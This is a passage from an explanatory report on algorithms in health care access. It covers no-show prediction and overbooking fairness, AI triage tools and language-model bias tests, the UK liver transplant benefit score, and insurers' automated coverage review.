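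The errors in Texas also differed by race. The model predicted about 14% fewer no-shows among Black patients than actually occurred. Whether that hurts them depends on how a clinic uses the predictions. A clinic that double-books the patients most likely to miss appointments would double-book Black patients less often than it would with accurate predictions, but a clinic that phones those patients would miss some Black patients who needed a call.

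### Personal characteristics in a commercial model

The University of California, San Francisco was the health system mentioned earlier that rejected overbooking on equity grounds. A team there examined Epic's model before turning it on. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, the inputs included ethnicity, body mass index and "financial class", roughly who pays the patient's bills. Flagel also lists religion. The team worried that overbooking based on these scores would systematically take care away from people who were already badly off.

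They rebuilt the model without the personal characteristics, but it still used patients' earlier no-shows, so they used the scores only for outreach. No-show rates at the 12 participating clinics fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. There was no control group, so other changes that year could account for some or all of the fall.

Vendors seem to be aware of concerns about these inputs. Laverty and colleagues note that the American supplier in the English pilot had removed sex, ethnicity and other protected characteristics from its model after worries about bias in the United States.

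### From a probability to a double-booked slot

*Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* (Parente, Salvatore and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the few overbooking algorithms that a clinic has run. Every evening, the software checked the MRI bookings for two days ahead. For each booking, it multiplied the length of the scan by a cautious estimate of the no-show probability (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Five 40-minute scans with an estimate of 20% each would yield five times eight minutes, or 40 minutes, which is enough for one more scan. The software then created an extra slot next to the booking with the highest no-show probability, and the next patient to call could have it.

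On days with overbooking, the centre did more scans and its machines were idle less, but patients waited slightly longer and staff worked slightly more overtime than on days without it. The researchers could not choose the overbooked days at random, so other differences between the days may have contributed to these results.

More elaborate software chooses the whole day's schedule at once. The usual objective is to minimize a weighted sum:

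cost = *a* × (patients' waiting time) + *b* × (provider's idle time) + *c* × (provider's overtime)

The weights are a value judgment. If *b* is ten times *a*, the software will make patients wait up to ten more minutes in total to save a doctor one idle minute.

Minimizing this sum tends to put the patients least likely to attend in the same slot. Suppose four patients want three slots, so two must share. Two attend with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.5. If the two 0.5 patients share, both turn up 25% of the time, and on average 0.45 slots are empty. If the two 0.9 patients share, both turn up 81% of the time, and on average 1.01 slots are empty. Putting the 0.5 patients together therefore reduces both waiting and idle time, but those two patients bear all the risk of a wait.

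Researchers have mostly tested such policies in computer simulations. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes several in which overbooking based on individual predictions beat random or uniform overbooking. It is hard to tell how many clinics work this way. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports, for instance, that departments at Mount Sinai respond differently to a high score.

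### Time in the waiting room

Suppose two patients share a 20-minute slot and each attends with probability 0.7. A patient who turns up has a 0.7 chance of finding the other one there and, if so, a 0.5 chance of going second and waiting 20 minutes. The average wait is

0.7 × 0.5 × 20 = 7 minutes.

Suppose the clinic double-books 40% of the patients in group A and 10% of those in group B. The mean wait is then 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 minutes in group A and 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 minutes in group B.

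The waits behind these averages are uneven. In group A, 14% of the patients who turn up wait 20 minutes and the rest do not wait. The example assumes that every visit takes 20 minutes, that everyone is punctual and that a clash does not delay the next patient. In a real clinic, a clash often would, so the slot after a double-booked one is also undesirable.

Other omissions may make the gap look bigger than it is. Clinics double-book people they expect to miss appointments, so the true attendance rate in shared slots is probably lower than 0.7. At 0.5, the average wait for someone who turns up falls to five minutes. Patients also wait for reasons other than overbooking. If everyone already waits 15 minutes, the totals are 17.8 and 15.7 minutes, and group A waits 13% longer instead of four times as long. The example also ignores a benefit of overbooking, which gives some patients an earlier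 appointment date.

### The Samorani study

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examined this using real patients' records. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at a large outpatient clinic on the East Coast of the United States, Jercich reports in *Study*. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% were Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc when this scheduling algorithm* (2023). Black patients had a higher no-show probability than other patients.

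When schedules used state-of-the-art predictions and the usual objective, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients. The researchers tried several ways of closing the gap, and the table compares each resulting schedule with the usual one.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Usual objective with full predictions | about 30% | none |
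| Same show probability for everyone | none | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the longest expected wait of any individual | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the racial group that waits longest | not significant | 1% |

Leaving out socio-economic data did not remove the gap, because past no-shows also correlate with race. Dropping individual predictions eliminated it, but those predictions were most of the clinic's reason for buying the software.

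The method in the last row is the "race-aware" objective. In simplified form, it replaces the waiting term in the cost with

*a* × max(*W*_A, *W*_B),

where *W*_A and *W*_B are the two groups' average waits. In the earlier example, only group A's 2.8 minutes would count, so the software could lower the cost by moving some double-bookings to group B. If the groups are the same size, it would stop when 25% of each were double-booked and both waited 1.75 minutes on average. The predictions themselves stay the same. This is probably why the method costs so little: there are patients with poor attendance odds in every racial group, so the software can still pair them up.

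The researchers calculated the 30% figure by building schedules from the clinic's data and working out how long patients would wait under them. They did not measure actual waits. Some of the coverage does not make this clear. Healthcare Brew wrote that an algorithm in use at the clinic had "forced" Black patients to wait longer, and INFORMS's press release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) presented the figure as something that happens at doctors' offices generally.

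Some studies have measured patients' actual waits, but they did not test whether overbooking lengthens waits more for Black patients. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* analysed records from SickKids, a children's hospital, for 2018 to 2021. The likelihood of waiting more than an hour varied with family income, the number of caregivers and the time of the appointment, but the analysis did not link those waits to overbooking. The Italian centre measured longer waits under overbooking, but it compared days, not racial groups. The calculation is convincing about what the usual objective does when no-show rates are unequal, but it does not measure how many Black patients have waited longer as a result.

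### Is a race-aware schedule defensible?

Samorani and colleagues start from the premise that it is wrong to punish Black patients for a lower predicted attendance rate. Harris, a co-author, argues in the INFORMS release that the causes, such as poor transport, are out of patients' control. This is a good argument against the usual schedule, but it applies equally to a white patient without a car. The race-aware objective equalizes average waits across racial groups, but within each group the patients predicted least likely to attend still get the shared slots, so a poor Black patient may still wait longer than a rich Black patient.

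Harris also calls the method a "win-win-win". It is hard to see how everyone can win when the schedule costs about the same overall and Black patients wait less. Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* is more direct and says that white patients would have to share the wait. That seems fair, since the clinic creates the wait for its own benefit and somebody has to bear it, but it leaves those patients worse off.

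In the United States, using race to schedule appointments may violate Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by organizations that take federal money, as most hospitals do. In March 2023, Samorani told Healthcare Brew that using protected characteristics to predict no-shows is legal and that health care is "quite unregulated" compared with lending or hiring. Three months later, the Supreme Court relied partly on Title VI when it ruled against race-conscious university admissions. A clinic could reply that it is evening out a burden that it created and denying nobody an appointment, but it would still be using race to decide who gets which slot.

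Ignoring race also carries a legal risk. The Regulatory Review reports that Case Western Reserve University professors Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski think unintentional discrimination by tools like this may violate federal civil rights law.

A clinic can reduce both risks by using race data to check whether Black patients wait longer, but not to assign slots. Researchers at the Rand Corporation argue that developers need race and ethnicity data to correct biased algorithms, as Kennedy reports in *Researchers Propose Framework to Ensure Equitable Healthcare Algorithms*. If the check finds a gap, the clinic could stop double-booking by score and use the scores to help patients attend.

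### Reminders, transport and flexible slots

According to Flagel, the review behind the earlier figures for calls and texts also covered three studies of model-guided overbooking and rated the certainty of any effect as very low. It found that patient navigators, staff who help people with practical obstacles, cut no-shows by 45% in a single trial. The table shows four randomized studies of calls and texts. The first three used a model to pick high-risk patients, and the last sent texts without prediction.

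| Setting | What patients received | No-show rate | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| American primary care, 2,247 patients | Reminder call | 22.8% | 29.2% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland, 5,840 patients | Call with offers of help | 33% | 36% |
| University Hospital Zurich, 734 appointments | Reminder call | 21.9% | 22.0% |
| 14 Israeli hospitals, 161,587 participants | Best-performing text message | 14.2% | 21.1%, with a generic text |

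The MetroHealth trial is the most relevant to race. Schedulers phoned patients and could offer transport or a telehealth visit to those who mentioned an obstacle. No-shows among Black patients were 36% with the calls and 42% without them, so the calls narrowed the racial gap. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) described this as "a 36% reduction", but 36% is apparently the no-show rate with the calls, and the relative reduction was about 14%. The trial cannot separate the effect of a free ride from that of the phone call.

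The Israeli result suggests that better wording can substantially reduce no-shows before a hospital buys a prediction model. In Zurich, patients who answered the phone missed fewer scans than those who did not (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer calls from a hospital are probably more likely to turn up anyway.

Calls also depend on staff to make them. In the first phase of the English pilot, staff phoned between 3% and 39% of eligible patients, and many staff were unsure whom to call. One of the three services with a significant fall in missed appointments had phoned just 3%, so it is hard to attribute the fall there to the calls.

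A reminder mostly helps people who forget. In *Missed Appointments*, Samuels, Ward and colleagues surveyed families who had missed visits to an urban children's clinic; 27% said they had forgotten and 21% reported trouble with transport. Only a quarter of the families they contacted completed the survey, and those with the most chaotic lives may be missing from it.

Changing the appointment itself may do more to reduce no-shows than sending reminders. *Nudging New York* analysed 53,149 visits at 11 health centres for disadvantaged patients. The strongest predictor of a no-show was whether the patient had a regular provider, followed by how far ahead the appointment was booked. Reminders made little difference. This evidence is observational, but it suggests holding back some slots for people who call that day or that week. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using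 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a comparison in which modest overbooking met more of the demand than this "open access" scheduling, but with more waiting and overtime.

*Closing the gap* found that telehealth was associated with fewer no-shows among Medicaid patients. In mental health care, though, Black patients had 3.7 times the odds of missing a telehealth visit and Hispanic patients had about 1.5 times the odds, while white patients missed fewer. A clinic that moves its high-risk patients to video by default could cause some of them to miss more visits.

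### AI agents that book by phone or chat

Conversational AI could ease the shortage of staff to call patients. An AI agent can phone hundreds of people, ask why a time does not suit them and offer another. It can also answer calls when receptionists are busy. Clinics have begun using such agents, but most published evidence is about small deployments.

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* describes an AI agent at the Espinosa Neuroscience Institute that takes several calls at once, books appointments and routes requests. The evaluation compares the three months before the agent was introduced (December 2025 to February 2026) with the three months after (March to May 2026). Because it compares winter with spring at a single practice, it cannot separate the agent's effect from seasonal changes in demand. Even if calls were answered faster,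 that would not prove that access improved, because lines also free up when callers give up on the agent.

The potential gain is clearest for language, because the human service can be poor. In *A qualitative mystery shopper study*, researchers had people phone clinics in Los Angeles, Houston and elsewhere to ask for a first appointment. Receptionists hung up more often on Spanish speakers, sometimes as soon as the caller asked whether anyone spoke Spanish.

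An AI agent called Ana, which speaks English and Spanish, phoned 1,878 patients who were due for bowel cancer screening and had no active online account. It explained the test and arranged delivery of a home kit. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities* reports higher uptake among the 517 Spanish speakers than among the English speakers. That is encouraging, but ordering a kit is simpler than finding an appointment, and the comparison does not show whether Spanish-speaking staff would have done as well. Calls from people can also help. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* reports that the rate of missed appointments among Spanish-speaking patients at a practice for teenagers and young adults fell from 27.2% to 24.1% after personal calls began, but this study also had no control group.

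About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", and *Evaluating LingualAI* reports little systematic evidence on how AI translation compares with certified interpreters. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, a British focus-group study published in 2026, likewise found little research on conversational agents that phone patients. Older automated phone systems with spoken menus have reached people with limited literacy or a basic phone. A chat assistant in a patient portal would miss many of them. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the MetroHealth trial, points out that minority patients are less likely to use portals.

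There is even less evidence on disability. A voice agent may not work for deaf callers or people whose speech it cannot transcribe, and a chat window may not work for blind patients if it is incompatible with their screen readers. A useful trial would measure how many disabled callers get an appointment they can attend, and how long the others take to reach a person.

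## Ordering waiting lists and triage queues

No-show software is used after a clinic has decided to book a patient. Other software influences who reaches that point first by ranking people who are waiting for a doctor, an operation or a reply.

### Emergency departments, waiting lists and inboxes

Nurses in American emergency departments sort patients on arrival with a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index. A level 1 patient needs life-saving treatment immediately, and a level 5 patient can wait. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a machine-learning tool that recommends a level within seconds, based on the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems.

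The tool estimates a patient's chances of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If the chance of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the reasons for the recommendation and can assign a different level.

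A referral or surgical waiting list moves over weeks or months. The hospital ranks patients whom a doctor has referred or listed for surgery, typically using the referral letter, diagnosis, test results and time waited. A specialist can usually move a patient up, but only if somebody notices that the patient has got worse. Doctors have much less freedom to do this on the UK's liver transplant list, discussed below.

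Patients also write to their doctors online, and software can sort the messages by how urgent the wording seems. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, propose that AI agents in kidney care could sort messages and coordinate referrals, among other tasks, with some cases passed to clinicians. They report no trial of this. Staff can open messages in any order, but they can only correct the ranking of a message they have read, and one that says "a bit breathless" may sit below twenty requests for repeat prescriptions.

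### When a ranking counts as clinical

Suppose a model gives a man with stomach pain a 70% chance of being admitted. The model is a clinical tool if a nurse uses that number to decide how soon a doctor should see him, but an administrative one if a manager uses the same number to plan how many beds the hospital will need tonight. The difference has legal consequences because US device law depends largely on the maker's stated purpose, and the EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

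The stated purpose does not determine how the patient is affected, though. If the manager holds a bed for the man because of his score, he may leave the emergency department sooner than a sicker patient with a lower score. Levin and colleagues call their tool clinical decision support, but they evaluate it by length of stay and hospital revenue.

Predicting admission is also different from judging urgency. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review published in 2026, notes that traditional triage scales sort people by urgency and were not designed to predict outcomes such as admission or death. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same evening. A frail patient with a slowly developing infection may need a bed but can safely wait an hour for it. Admission also depends on doctors'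 decisions, so, like spending, it is a proxy for need.

### Why mistakes cost more in a busy queue

Suppose one doctor sees high-priority and low-priority patients. The doctor always takes a waiting high-priority patient first, but never interrupts a consultation. Let ρ_H and ρ_L be the fractions of time the doctor spends with high-priority and low-priority patients, and let ρ = ρ_H + ρ_L be the fraction of time the doctor is busy. Let *W*_H and *W*_L be each group's average wait to see the doctor.

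A high-priority patient waits for the current consultation to end and for any high-priority patients ahead, which takes *W*_H on average. A low-priority patient arriving at the same moment waits for all of that, and also for the low-priority patients ahead (ρ_L*W*_L on average) and for high-priority patients who arrive later and go in first (ρ_H*W*_L). So

*W*_L = *W*_H + ρ_L*W*_L + ρ_H*W*_L = *W*_H + ρ*W*_L,

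and therefore

*W*_L = *W*_H / (1 − ρ).

At 50% utilization the low class waits twice as long as the high class. At 90% it waits ten times as long.

The table shows this in minutes for a doctor, assuming that a third of patients are high priority and that consultations average 20 minutes but vary randomly in length, following an exponential distribution.

| Share of time the doctor is busy | High-priority wait | Low-priority wait | Extra wait for an urgent patient put in the low class |
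|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 min | 24 min | 12 min |
| 80% | 22 min | 109 min | 87 min |
| 90% | 26 min | 257 min | 231 min |
| 95% | 28 min | 556 min | 528 min |

The same mistake delays an urgent patient by 12 minutes in a clinic that is 50% busy and by almost four hours in one that is 90% busy. A model's error rate is therefore of little use for predicting how much harm the model will do unless one also knows how crowded the department is.

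Ranking too many patients as urgent also does harm, because it lengthens the wait in both classes. At 90% utilization, if the software puts half of the patients in the high-priority class instead of a third, the high-priority wait rises from 26 to 33 minutes and the low-priority wait from 257 to 327. The average over all patients stays at 180 minutes, because changing the order does not make the doctor faster.

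The formula assumes that patients arrive at random at a steady average rate, that nobody leaves before being seen, that each class is served in order of arrival, and that the queue has settled into its long-run pattern. The tenfold ratio also holds with several doctors if consultation times follow the same exponential distribution for both classes. In a real emergency department, arrivals cluster at certain hours, nurses recheck people in the waiting room and some patients walk out, so the ratio could be quite different. If patients join a surgical list faster than the hospital can operate on them, ρ is above 1 and the formula does not apply. The low-priority wait then keeps growing until people go elsewhere, give up or die.

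### Triage tools in working hospitals

Levin and colleagues analysed 170,723 visits to three emergency departments in one American health system, from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department adopted the tool. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, they attributed 15.6 minutes of the fall to the tool.

Most of the gain probably came from sending patients down a different route, which can save time in a way that reordering one queue cannot. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5, whom departments often treat in a fast-track area without a bed, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The share at level 3, where waits tend to be longest, fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. This shift is good for patients whom the tool correctly identifies as low-risk but dangerous for anyone it wrongly moves down. The economic paper does not cover patients' medical outcomes,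 which are in an earlier publication.

The study had no control group. The departments handled 9.6% more visits after adopting the tool, which the researchers attributed to the time saved. But the first department adopted it in May 2021, so its "before" period included a pandemic winter, and some of the increase may be patients coming back. The analysis also left out the 2.2% of visits in which patients left before staff had decided what to do with them. These patients are among the people long waits affect most.

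Some of the paper's authors work for the tool's vendor, and hospitals have a financial reason to like the results because revenue rose by $15.4 million. The paper estimates that $12.6 million of that was extra operating margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every additional visit costs as much as the average one.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger effects from a study that randomly assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system or one of two standard triage scales. Patients in the AI group had 61% lower odds of dying in the department than those sorted by the Manchester scale, and 4.42% had complications, compared with 10.25% of the Manchester group.

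Random assignment makes the trial stronger than a before-and-after comparison. Still, it is hard to believe that a change in sorting alone more than halved complications, since what happens after triage also affects them. The paper has only one author, and another hospital should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

Reports from hospitals are encouraging but hard to interpret. TechTarget reported that fewer patients left without being seen after UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts introduced a triage tool, but the hospital was running other improvement projects at the same time. One nurse there became convinced of the tool's value when a patient she had ranked lower than it recommended had a seizure about 20 minutes later. Such cases are limited evidence because those in which the tool ranked a patient too high and the patient was fine are less likely to be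 retold.

Research has focused more on accuracy than on waits. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review from October 2026, prioritized accuracy measures in its pooled statistics and covered workflow, equity and cost in a narrative summary. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025) likewise describes the effects in real departments as understudied. So automated triage may well shorten visits, but there is little evidence that it makes them safer.

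### Language models on written cases and old records

Language models can read a nurse's free-text notes, which older triage models mostly could not use. An early test of one at the University of California, San Francisco, drew on records of 251,000 visits. Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, reported that the model was as good as a physician at picking which patients needed to be seen first. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, criticize an earlier comparison of this kind because it used notes that clinicians write after triage, when they know much more.

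Lee and colleagues tested models using only information available at triage. The cases came from the Emergency Severity Index handbook and from hospital records in the United States and South Korea. The table compares the handbook cases with 1,000 American patients. "Under-triage" means the model assigned a less urgent level than the recorded one.

| Method | Correct, handbook cases | Correct, American records | Under-triage, American records |
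|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 78.7% | 56.8% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o shown 40 similar past patients | 82.0% | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a simple prompt | 65.2% | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Smaller neural network trained on past patients | not tested | 67.9% | 18.8% |

GPT-4o with a simple prompt did far worse on real records than on the handbook's cases, which are tidy and complete. Showing it similar past patients helped a lot, probably because hospitals have their own unwritten triage habits. With those examples, it was still only as accurate as the smaller network, but it under-triaged fewer people.

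"Correct" on the American records means agreement with the nurse on duty, who may have been wrong. The Korean records are a better test because experts reviewed the triage levels afterwards. On those records, GPT-4o with a simple prompt was right 52.0% of the time. It also made the opposite kind of mistake, rating 35.2% of the Korean patients as too urgent. A hospital could not safely assume that a model will err in the same direction on its own patients as it did elsewhere.

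These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. No nurse used the models' answers in either the handbook test or the test on old records, and no patient waited because of them.

### Changing only the patient's description

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a patient's sex or race changes the ranking. They took 205 real cases, dropped those with mostly missing data, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining case that differed only in sex and race. That gave 2,280 versions. Formally, if *x* is the clinical information and *d* the demographic description, they checked whether

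*f*(*x*, *d*₁) = *f*(*x*, *d*₂)

for every pair of descriptions, where *f* is the triage level that the model assigns.

Five of the seven models showed statistically significant differences by race, and three by sex. The largest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 for identical symptoms, where a lower number means higher priority. Asking the model to reason step by step cut the gap from 0.67 to about 0.23.

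Lee and colleagues report that white men were the least favoured group in every model, but their averages show this for only three of the seven. The direction of the bias is still surprising, since minority patients usually get worse treatment from the health system. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they did not test that explanation.

In a larger experiment, summarized in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups got mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as others. The models recommended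 advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

Ranking a patient higher can delay care for that patient or for others. A patient with chest pain who gets an unnecessary psychiatric assessment might wait longer for a heart test, and at 90% utilization, every patient wrongly moved up the queue delays others.

These swap tests are good evidence that a description can change a model's answer, because nothing else in the case changes. But they miss some kinds of bias. The spending score from the 2019 study would have passed because it did not use race as an input. A model can also pass and still be inaccurate. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant difference by sex or race, but it under-triaged 43.4% of the American patients.

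### The UK's liver transplant score

The UK uses a statistical formula to rank patients waiting for a liver transplant. Public scrutiny of it has shown how one modelling choice can reorder a whole waiting list, though the formula is used in clinical allocation and so is not administrative AI in the strict sense. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the list, 781 people were on it on 31 March 2025. About 70% of people who join the non-emergency list get a liver within two years.

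Until 2018 the UK offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain. The replacement is a national list. When a liver from a donor who has suffered brain death becomes available, software gives each compatible adult a Transplant Benefit Score:

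TBS = *M*₂ − *M*₁

Here *M*₂ is the patient's predicted survival over five years with that liver, and *M*₁ is their predicted survival over five years if they stay on the list. Each is the area under a survival curve up to the five-year mark,

*M* = ∫₀⁵ *S*(*t*) d*t*,

where *S*(*t*) is the predicted chance of being alive after *t* years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

The models use Cox regression, a standard method for estimating how factors such as age and blood results change the risk of death over time. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the original list model used data on 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the transplant model used data on 3,484 operations from the same years.

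### How the five-year cap affected younger patients

A hypothetical 60-year-old would live one more year without a liver transplant and 15 with one, while a hypothetical 30-year-old would live two and a half years without and 40 with. The transplant would add 14 years to the older patient's life and 37.5 to the younger one's. But the score counts only the first five years. Allowing for the chance of an early death, it might credit both patients with 4.5 years after a transplant. The 60-year-old would then score 3.5 and the 30-year-old 2, so the older patient would get the liver.

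Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that something close to this happened. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so *M*₂ is around 4.5 years for most groups and hardly affects the order. The score mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant. The developers chose a five-year cap because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would understate the benefit to younger people.

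BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* (2023) reports that before the change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Afterwards the gap was 156 days. Despite the headline, the roughly fourfold increase is in the gap between the age groups, and the story does not give the younger patients' new average wait.

Attia and colleagues calculated that some older patients who were not yet ill enough to join the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very urgent disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, quotes this finding. Narayanan and colleagues quote a broader claim, which may be too strong, by the liver specialist Palak Trivedi, who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority "no matter how ill".

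Cancer patients also lost priority. The developers had fitted separate models for people with and without cancer, which together predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. In the first three years of the scheme, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. A reader's comment below Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a reply by Raj and colleagues, who argue that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That could justify ranking some of them lower, but it does not explain why having cancer should improve anyone's predicted survival.

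Better data would help only up to a point. Few people are still waiting after two years, so there is little evidence about survival on the list beyond that. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians estimated later survival using other registries and clinical knowledge. The sickest patients also tended to get transplants and leave the data, which would make waiting look safer than it is. To correct for this, the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, but this left the estimates very uncertain.

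### What patients and doctors could do about a low score

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found that her doctors could not override the score and she had no way to appeal. She learned how her age affected it from a web calculator that an outside surgeon and his team had built.

Doctors had some discretion elsewhere. Centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) calls this a lifeline for some patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that often starts in early adulthood. When the software offered a liver to a named patient during the pandemic, centres were also told under the scheme to consider any suitable patient, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring report. The report also records that an untested software change in September 2019 affected the number of patients in the rankings until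 staff removed it about a week later.

Officials defend the scheme by saying it saves lives. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that helping one group would inevitably disadvantage another. Narayanan and colleagues accept the new system saves more lives than the old one, though they suspect some of the improvement came from sharing livers nationally.

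These are serious arguments, but they do not justify the cap. NHS Blood and Transplant's public description of the system, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, lists its two aims as reducing deaths on the waiting list and gaining more years of life from each liver. Ranking people by how soon they will die serves the first aim, but a score that ignores everything after year five is poorly suited to the second.

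NHS Blood and Transplant revised the models in 2022 to correct the problem with cancer patients but kept the cap. It later commissioned a formal review. PSC Support's September 2025 response to the draft report describes recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, to consider quality of life, to let patients and doctors calculate scores, and to introduce an appeals process immediately. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

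NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), took effect the following month and lists only two changes from the previous version, one to the number of livers accepted at a time and one to the criteria for splitting a liver between two patients. In a paper from late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant staff wrote that they were still helping to evaluate and implement changes from the review.

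## Insurers' automated review of coverage

Patients at the bottom of a triage list have to wait, but those whose insurer refuses to pay have to find the money, appeal or go without, even if a doctor has ordered the care and a bed is free.

Insurers can refuse coverage at several points. They decide before treatment in prior authorization, and after the hospital or doctor has billed for the care in claims review, when the dispute is about who pays. During a long stay in a nursing facility, the insurer also reviews the case periodically and can stop paying from a certain date. The patient can sometimes stay after that date but may owe the full cost.

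The most detailed evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so an insurer that spends less on care can keep more. By 2023 the plans covered more than 30 million people, over half of those eligible. Traditional Medicare mostly checks claims after patients receive care, whereas Medicare Advantage insurers often require approval first. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), Medicare Advantage insurers received more than 46 million prior authorization requests in 2022 and fully or partly denied about 3.4 million of them, or 7.4%. In the late 1980s, when prior authorization was spreading, reviewers mostly negotiated with doctors and denied an estimated 1% to 2% of requests.

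The Senate investigation focused on post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. A skilled nursing facility provides daily nursing or therapy, an inpatient rehabilitation facility provides more intensive therapy, and a long-term acute care hospital treats very ill patients who need extended hospital care. Insurers have a strong financial reason to review requests for care in these facilities closely. In 2022, traditional Medicare spent about $14,650 on an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, compared with about $1,907 on 30 days of care at home.

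### One stay, from forecast to appeal

On June 3, 2019, a patient entered a skilled nursing facility. A forecasting tool called nH Predict projected that the patient would need 16.6 days of care, based on the experience of similar patients. On the 17th day, according to the patient's lawyer, the company behind the tool denied coverage.

That company, naviHealth, reviews post-acute care for several insurers. It began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, so this patient probably had a different insurer. Optum, the UnitedHealth Group division that sold the spending score in the 2019 study, bought naviHealth in 2020. The company explains its process in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing that includes sworn statements from naviHealth managers.

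Before a patient can enter a skilled nursing facility, a naviHealth clinician, such as a nurse or physical therapist, reviews the request. The clinician can approve it but cannot deny it. If the clinician is unsure that the patient meets Medicare's criteria, they refer the request to a physician, called a medical director, who decides. From 2019 until May 2023, the clinician also ran an nH Predict report when making this referral.

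The report estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will have and how much their abilities will improve. It also estimates where they will go after the stay, how much help they will need there and how likely they are to return to hospital. The model uses data only from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

Once the patient is in the facility, a care coordinator, also a nurse or therapist, uses the report to plan for discharge, for example by ordering equipment for the home, and to help choose the date of the next coverage review. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. The director, a physician, is supposed to ask whether the patient still needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only such a facility can provide.

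If the physician says no, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. The patient gets a more detailed explanation only after appealing. Appeals against the end of a stay are separate from, and faster than, appeals against a refused prior authorization request, which go first to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the patient can then appeal to a federal hearings office, an appeals council and finally a federal judge.

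UnitedHealth says that its physicians do not rely on nH Predict to deny care. That could be true even if the tool affects denials, because it helps decide when a physician looks at the case. Suppose a patient still needs care, and at each review there is a 5% chance that the insurer wrongly ends payment. With two reviews during the stay, the chance of a wrongful ending is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%,

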